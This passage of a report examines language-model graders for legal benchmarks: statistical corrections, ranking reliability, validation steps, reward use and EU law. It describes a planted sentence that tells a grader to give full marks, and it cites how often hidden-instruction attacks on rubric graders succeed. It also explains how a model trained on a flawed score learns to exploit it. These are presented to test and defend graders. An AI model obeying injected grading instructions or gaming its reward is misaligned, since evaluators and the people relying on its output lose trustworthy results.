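estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on everything − grader's rate on the sample)

The estimate is the 69% just calculated when λ = 1, and the lawyers' 68%, without using the grader, when λ = 0. The method sets λ from the data, and the worse the grader tracks the human verdicts, the closer λ is to zero.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (a different group from the one behind the court simulation), compared these methods. They proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the correction formula in large samples, and it also did better in their simulations. Their variance formulas show how much this matters for the two legal graders. The table gives the number of human-checked answers each method needs to be as precise as 100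 answers graded by people alone, assuming that the grader can mark unlimited further answers:

| Method | Fire-safety grader | LEGAL-UQA grader |
|---|---|---|
| Correction formula | 75 | 535 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 53 | 240 |
| PPI++ | 43 | 84 |

With the fire-safety grader, all three methods save human work, and PPI++ saves more than half of it. With the LEGAL-UQA grader, using the correction formula would require more than five times as many human labels as ignoring the grader and averaging the labels. When people accept almost every answer, a small human sample gives a precise average, and the grader mostly adds noise.

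Lee and colleagues similarly found that if a grader is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, correcting its score with the formula can beat averaging the human labels only when that accuracy is above about 85%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough. Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that when the grader is no more accurate than the models it evaluates, correction cannot reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

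The correction formula has one advantage over prediction-powered inference, which assumes that the checked sample resembles the full set. If lawyers checked last year's judgments, half of which were wrong, and the models have since improved, the grader's average error will have changed even if its sensitivity and specificity have not. Prediction-powered inference would then be biased, but the formula would still be valid. Checking a fresh random sample of the judgments being scored avoids the problem.

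Researchers are still developing other methods. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), for example, sets upper limits on the grader's error rates instead of relying entirely on estimates from a small sample.

### When a ranking survives

Many readers care less about a model's exact score than about which model is better. If a pass-or-fail grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model, its errors shrink the differences but leave the order intact:

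measured gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The fire-safety grader's multiplier is 0.82, so a true lead of ten points would appear as about eight. Only a grader that does worse than chance would reverse the order, although random error can still hide a narrow lead in a small test set.

*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) showed that the guarantee does not extend to scales with three or more levels. For example, the three labels for matching a court's reasons are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. Suppose half of Model X's reasons are equivalent to the court's and half are not, for a true average of 0.50. Of Model Y's reasons, 90% are partially equivalent and the rest are not equivalent, for a true average of 0.45. The grader's only mistake is to label half of all partially equivalent reasons "equivalent", whichever model gave them. X still scores 0.50, but Y's score rises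 to 0.675, which puts it ahead of X.

Vossler and colleagues found that model rankings were robust on some general benchmarks but not on others. For civil judgments, the risk of a distorted ranking is greatest when one model often comes close to the court's reasoning and another is either right or completely wrong.

With pass-or-fail grading, the ranking of two models can reverse when the grader's error rates differ between them, as happened in LEGAL-UQA. People accepted 122 of the 124 answers by Gemini 1.5 Flash and 119 of those by Gemma 4. The grader accepted 104 and 109, which puts Gemma ahead. The published percentages imply that it wrongly rejected 19 of Flash's correct answers but only 12 of Gemma's. Flash's answers were about half as long as the references, so they may have looked incomplete. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 1.5 Pro also wrote short answers and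 the grader accepted 113 of them. The human scores differ by only three answers, so neither order is firmly established.

The correction formula makes this error worse if a researcher uses the same error rates for every model. It divides the measured gap by the multiplier, which is 0.65 for this grader, so Gemma's false lead grows from 4.0 points to 6.2. The weakest model, mT5, shows the same problem in a single score:

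| Model | Measured | Corrected with shared rates | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.9% | 91.0% | 98.4% |
| Gemma 4 | 87.9% | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| mT5 | 65.3% | 62.5% | 74.2% |

For mT5, the correction moves the score in the wrong direction. The grader rejected about 20% of mT5's right answers, compared with 9% for the other eight models, so the shared sensitivity is too high for mT5. The shared specificity mainly reflects how well the grader detects mT5's mistakes, because mT5 gave 32 of the 49 wrong answers. The other 17 provide little evidence of how well the grader detects the stronger models' mistakes.

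*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case with biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge benchmark. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but its raw score from one grader, Mistral Large, was 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points, so a reader would have been very confident that the worse model was better.

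The warning signs were clear in the diagnostics, where sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.09 for Gemma's answers, barely better than chance, and 0.38 for Qwen's. Estimating separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ with separate samples estimated the lead at about 15 points, which was in the right direction but too large.

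A shared correction can mislead even when there is no clear warning sign. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the grader's quality did not differ significantly between them, but the shared correction still put Gemma 3 about nine points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting both of the grader's error rates for each model, with intervals. To compare two models that write civil judgments, lawyers would have to check a sample from each, which doubles the work.

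An easier check is to repeat the comparison with a second grader. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, using 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena that users had already voted on. The questions are general and have no reference answer, so graders have more room to disagree than when they compare a judgment with the court's. Five graders each ranked the same nine models. Kendall's tau between each grader's ranking and the users' ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, with a median of 0.67.

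Users clearly preferred one model over the other in 23 pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each matched the users' preference on 22 of them, but both got the same pair wrong, so comparing the two graders did not reveal the error. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and matched the users on seven. Requiring a second grader to agree removed most of Luna's mistakes, but left a conclusion for only eight of the 23 pairs. Without the users' votes, a researcher could not tell which of these situations applied.

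Grading more answers would not solve this either. In resampling tests with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Luna's verdicts did not settle on the users' preference for 16 of the 23 pairs, and Claude Opus 5.5's did not for eight.

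## When can such a score be relied on, and for what?

Whether a score is reliable enough depends on its use. A grader that ranks nine models almost correctly may still be wrong about a particular borrower's case. Before relying on its scores, researchers need to know how often the grader is wrong on texts like theirs and whom its mistakes would harm.

Nagl proposes seven safeguards for graders. The review concerns law exams, and Nagl does not claim that its findings transfer to draft judgments. Each safeguard has some support on its own, but the combination is new and untested:

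| Safeguard | Tested so far | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| A rubric for each task that credits arguments | Raised most graders' agreement with human markers on law exams | Credit for defensible alternatives; follow-on errors |
| A quoted passage for every credit, which code looks up in the answer | In use in a grader outside law | Whether the passage justifies the points |
| Test answers with known scores | Hidden instructions, which succeeded in 56.9% of attacks on rubric-based graders | Alternative solutions and follow-on errors |
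| Repeated runs, with the variation split by source | On school essays | On legal answers |
| Comparison with blind, independent human grades | On several sets of exam answers | Accepting several grades where the law is open |
| Doubtful answers go to the examiner | Raised agreement on one physics exam | Whether examiners correct a confident mistake |
| A record of versions, prompts and human changes | No test cited | Which records an explanation to a candidate needs |

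The procedure below adapts these safeguards to civil outcomes. None of the graders of court judgments described earlier has been through all of it.

### Choose the items and the cases

Lawyers list the orders that matter in each test case before they see any candidate judgment. For the invented loan case, three yes-or-no items would be enough: the borrower must pay, the sum is 108,000, and the guarantor owes nothing. Other cases need items for an interest rate and its starting date, a counterclaim, or an order to leave a house. Nagl prefers yes-or-no items because assessors agree more on them than on partial credit, but keeps "uncertain" and "not applicable" separate from "no". Without those options, a grader has to guess when a candidate judgment never mentions the guarantor.

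The lawyers should also decide in advance which errors make a judgment fail outright. Candidates A and B each satisfy two of the three items, although A gets the sum wrong by 12,000 and B orders someone who owes nothing to pay 108,000. If the lawyers consider B's error fatal, they have to write that into the rule, because the grader in the Polish exam gave such errors far too little weight. Where the law supports another outcome, the list should include that outcome and the orders that follow from it.

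A random sample of 100 cases with the mix that Liu and colleagues found would contain about 60 partial wins and only 14 complete losses, which is too few to estimate an error rate for that group. A better sample would have, say, 100 cases of each outcome type, including some with several parties in each group.

Overall accuracy has to weight each type of outcome by how often it occurs. Suppose a grader is right on 98% of complete wins, 80% of partial wins and 96% of complete losses. The simple average is 91%, but accuracy across Liu and colleagues' cases would be 87%, because most of those cases are partial wins.

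The sample also needs enough wrong candidates, which are scarce when the models are good. Researchers can sample separately from the judgments the grader passed and those it failed, and again weight the results afterwards. They should use different cases for improving the prompt and for the final test, and keep all candidates for the same case in the same set. Otherwise, they might adjust the prompt using one model's judgment in the loan case, then test it on another model's judgment in the same dispute.

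### Have lawyers grade blind and report every cell

At least three lawyers mark the sample independently, without seeing the name of the model that wrote each judgment or the grader's verdict. According to Nagl, second markers are drawn towards a grade they have already seen.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) provides an example of this step from outside law. Five experts relabelled a stratified sample of the graders' decisions without knowing the graders' labels or which model had written the answers. The graders agreed with the experts about as well as pairs of experts agreed with each other.

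*DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, includes one of the larger checks of model graders against legal experts. Ten experts, three per session, gave 1,265 labels on 422 rubric items. The panel of graders had an average kappa of 0.848 with the experts on both scores checked, compared with 0.753 and 0.792 among the experts themselves. A single grader might not do as well, because pooling several graders' verdicts removes some of their individual errors. The alternative annotator test described earlier gives a fairer comparison between a single grader and a single lawyer.

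Researchers who choose between several graders need a fresh sample to measure how well the chosen one agrees with experts. For PLawBench, Shi and colleagues compared three models' grades with those of at least three experts per answer and chose Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On the consultation tasks, they used four models' answers to 20 items, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview's own. With so few items, its lead is probably partly due to luck, and perhaps also to bias toward its own answers. Its agreement with experts could well be lower on new answers.

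The results should give the number of correct passes, false passes, correct fails and false fails for each outcome type and each model. From these four counts, readers can calculate kappa and both error rates and apply the correction formula from the previous section, which they can't do from a single percentage. The results should also include confidence intervals. If the grader agrees with the lawyers on 90 of 100 partial wins, its true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%.

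### Test judgments with a known score

Lawyers' time limits the size of that sample, but researchers can make many more test items by altering real judgments. The unaltered judgment of the court serves as the reference, and an altered copy serves as the candidate. Since the researchers know exactly what they changed, they also know the correct score. For the loan case, the tests could look like this:

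| Change to the court's judgment | Correct response |
|---|---|
| None | Full marks |
| The lender has to pay the borrower | Wrong debtor; the judgment fails |
| 108,000 becomes 180,000 | Payment score of 0.60; the debtor is still right |
| The guarantor also has to pay 108,000 | Wrong additional debtor; the judgment fails |
| "The borrower owes the lender 108,000 and must pay it; the guarantor owes nothing" | Full marks for the orders |
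| Three extra pages restate the arguments | No change |
| A sentence at the end tells the grader to give full marks | No change |
| The text contains only the facts | Close to zero |

The fourth test would reveal that ChJGBench's payment score ignores debtors who appear only in the candidate judgment. The fifth test matters as much as the tests with errors, because a grader that fails every judgment with unfamiliar wording would be useless even though it would catch all the planted errors.

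Nagl suggests similar tests for reasoning. If the researcher deletes the decisive reason, the answer should lose the credit for it. If the researcher adds an invented authority, the answer should gain no credit. An answer that takes another defensible route should keep its credit. To test follow-on errors, the researcher changes an early decision and adapts the later steps to it, for example by treating the 12,000 in the loan case as interest and then ordering 120,000. The score should fall only as far as the lawyers' rule for such errors allows.

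Passing these tests is a minimum requirement, because planted errors are usually more clear-cut than the ones models make, and a grader that resists one hidden instruction may follow another. Failing them is still informative, and the tests are very easy to repeat.

### Fix the version and send doubtful cases to a person

A validation result applies to one combination of model, prompt, item list, code and settings. If any of these changes, researchers should rerun the altered judgments and have the new version mark the same human-marked texts as the old one. If they correct the item list halfway through, they also have to regrade every judgment the change affects, including those from models tested months earlier.

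Asking the grader to quote the order behind each verdict makes many mistakes easy to find. Code can check that the quoted words appear in the judgment, but not that the grader understood them. For example, a candidate might mention the guarantor's liability only to reject it. A quotation that code cannot find is the grader's error, so Nagl would never deduct points for it. The grader should try again or leave the grading to a person.

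However confident the grader is, a person should also review the grade when a second run gives a different verdict, the judgment's reasoning contradicts its operative part, the lawyers' list does not cover the outcome, or the score is near the pass mark. A person should also check a small random sample of apparently clear cases to catch some of the mistakes that these signs miss.

This can leave a lot of work for people. In one calculus exam that Nagl cites, people had to mark about 70% of the items for the results to reach human accuracy. If civil judgments needed the same share, the model would save about 30% of the marking.

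### What a grader saves

The main argument for using language models as graders is that they save lawyers' time. The lawyers in JUDGMENTBENCH took a median of 4.7 minutes to score a text. At that rate, one lawyer would need about 1,160 hours to score nine models' judgments in the 1,650 civil cases of ChJGBench, and having three lawyers score each judgment would take almost 3,500 hours in total. Having three lawyers score a validation sample of 300 judgments would take about 70 hours in total. These estimates are probably too low, because comparing two judgments is likely to take longer than scoring one short text, but the ratio between them would stay the same.

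Grading with a model moves some of the human work to an earlier stage. Each PLawBench question, with its rubric, took about three expert hours to build, or roughly 2,550 hours for all 850. Researchers can then reuse the rubrics to grade any number of models. Extract-and-compare needs less preparation because the court has already written the reference.

Graders also apply one standard to thousands of texts, whereas Hufeld's markers differed by more than six points on a typical exam answer. *BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark for US legal briefs, reports some evidence that experts prefer a grader's scores to human ones. In a small study, people rated how good each score was, from 1 to 5. For summaries of arguments, the grader's scores received an average rating of 4.6, while the averages for individual human assessors ranged from 2.4 to 4.2. For completing arguments, the grader averaged 4.9 and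 the human assessors 3.1 to 4.3. However, the grader gave a written justification with each score, and a well-written justification can make a doubtful score look right.

### Comparing models

When a benchmark ranks models in the wrong order, researchers draw wrong conclusions and a law firm may buy the worse product, but the error does not decide anyone's case. Benchmarking is also the use with the best evidence. Nagl considers a grader with expert rubrics, validated against legal experts, the best-supported design for legal benchmarks.

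A grader can rank systems more reliably than it judges single criteria, and one reason is that its individual mistakes partly cancel out in an average. On LexRubric, a benchmark of Chinese legal consultations and exam questions included in Nagl's review, the grader and the experts had a kappa of only 0.59 on single criteria, but their rankings of the models were much closer, with a Kendall's tau of 0.80. For summaries of German judgments written for the press, a grader's ranking of ten systems correlated with the experts' at 0.94.

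Such a ranking is less useful for choosing the better of two good models. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025), a grader and a professional lawyer evaluated answers to the same 50 legal questions. Both ranked Llama 3 (70B) last, but the grader ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first, while the lawyer ranked it second.

None of these texts were civil judgments. The evidence on civil judgments is more limited, but it supports using a grader to find large differences in how well models reproduce stated orders and sums. Showing that one model is slightly better than another requires human marks for both.

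### Rewarding a model in training

Developers can also use a grader's scores as a reward when training a model. The model writes several judgments for the same case, the grader scores them, and training makes judgments like the higher-scoring ones more likely. A grading error harms the developer first, but it also harms anyone who later relies on the trained model, because the model may repeat the rewarded mistake in every similar case.

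Rare false passes matter much more when a grader's score is used to train a model than when it is used in a benchmark. The grader of fire-safety answers accepted only 3.2% of wrong answers. Suppose a model being trained writes 16 judgments for a hard case, all wrong, and a grader with the same error rate marks them. If the grader's errors are independent, there is a 41% chance it accepts at least one. Training would then push the model towards that judgment. If the grader keeps accepting the same kind of mistake, the model will learn to make it more often, and the 3.2% error rate will no longer apply to the model's judgments.

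Training a model on a score rewards it for exploiting gaps in the scoring rule. ChJGBench's payment score, for example, doesn't penalize naming extra debtors, so a model rewarded only with that score would do best to order every defendant to pay whenever it is unsure who is liable. When the score is used only as a benchmark, models that don't know the rule will exploit this gap only by accident.

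None of the studies of civil judgments described here tested a grader as a training reward. The closest evidence is the law-exam experiment by Elganayni and colleagues, in which instructions tuned to a strict grader transferred less well to another grader.

Developers who still train a model against a grader can best justify rewarding items that code can compare after extraction, such as the debtor and the sum, provided that the score also penalises extra orders. They would also need a second grader that plays no part in the reward, and lawyers to check new samples throughout training, because a check before training covers only the kind of judgment the model wrote at that time.

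### Assisting a human assessor

A lawyer can use a grader to find the orders in two long judgments and set them side by side, or to suggest a mark. Hu and colleagues' grader copied stated items accurately, which supports the first use. The evidence for relying on suggested marks is much weaker. If the mark is for an exam, an error may cause the candidate to fail.

A human assessor may not correct the model's mistakes, because people are drawn towards a grade they have seen. Nagl therefore recommends that examiners form their own view first. The model can then serve as a second reader, and the examiner rechecks answers where the two marks differ widely. A review of such differences on US law exams found mistakes by both the professor and the model. Nagl calls using a model as a second reader plausible but barely tested.

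EU law limits what an examiner may leave to the grader. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions: explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. Even then, there must be safeguards, which may include the right to have a person intervene.

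Having a person sign off the result may not be enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In the SCHUFA case of 2023 (C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice held that a score is itself an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on it. Nagl concludes that an examiner who adopts a model's grade as given risks making a solely automated decision. How much review is enough remains unsettled. German exam law goes further and requires examiners to read and evaluate every script personally, and the GDPR's exceptions do not remove that duty.

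The EU's AI Act also classes systems for evaluating learning outcomes as high-risk because, according to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, they can shape a person's career and ability to earn a living. Providers will have to meet requirements for accuracy, logging and robustness. A university that uses such a system will have to tell candidates about it and put competent people in charge of it, with the authority to intervene.

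A system stays in this class even when a human is involved, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but Nagl thinks a system that proposes a grade is unlikely to qualify.

These high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their start date at 2 December 2027 for both education and courts. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so many academic benchmarks should be exempt.

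### Contributing to a decision about a real party

Here the borrower or the guarantor bears the consequences of the error. An appeal may correct it, but only if they notice the error and can afford the appeal.

The evidence does not support letting a grader's score influence who wins. Nearly all the tests of outcome grading supplied the court's decision for comparison. A live case has no decision yet, so the grader would have to work out the right result itself. Nagl cites evidence that, without a reference answer, graders agree with experts only on questions they can answer themselves. In the solar-cell test described earlier, the best-documented grader was wrong about a quarter of the time when it lacked the correct answers.

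A more modest use is to check a judge's finished draft for omissions, such as a claim that has no corresponding order. This relies more on finding text than on deciding the law, though a court would still need to test it on its own cases.

The AI Act makes a similar distinction by classing as high-risk any system that helps a court research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a particular case. Systems used in the same way by bodies that settle disputes outside court are also high-risk if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. *Recital 61* gives possible bias, errors and opacity as the reasons.

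Examples from the European Commission show where the limits might be:

- A system that drafts decisions in small-claims cases is high-risk, and no exception applies because its output is so close to the decision.
- A system that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and points out factual questions it leaves open may be exempt. It must not suggest how to answer them or assess anyone's credibility.
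- A system that turns a judgment into a summary for the press falls outside the high-risk class.

If the judge used a grader to check whether the draft reached the right result, the grader would probably be high-risk under the Act, because it would be applying the law to the facts of the case. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, are not binding, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes. They exclude tools used by the parties' own lawyers from the court category, so a lender's lawyer could use a grader to assess a draft claim and the grader would fall outside it.

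Until December 2027, Article 22 is therefore the more immediate EU limit. It protects the borrower and the guarantor only if they are individuals, because the GDPR doesn't cover companies. If a dispute-resolution platform relied heavily on a grader's score to reject a person's claim, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the score itself could count as the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR could still change, because the EU is revising the regulation. The campaign group EDRi reported that the member states' first compromise draft dropped a proposal to weaken the article. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) gives February 2027 as the expected date for Parliament's position. The two sides can negotiate a final text only after that.
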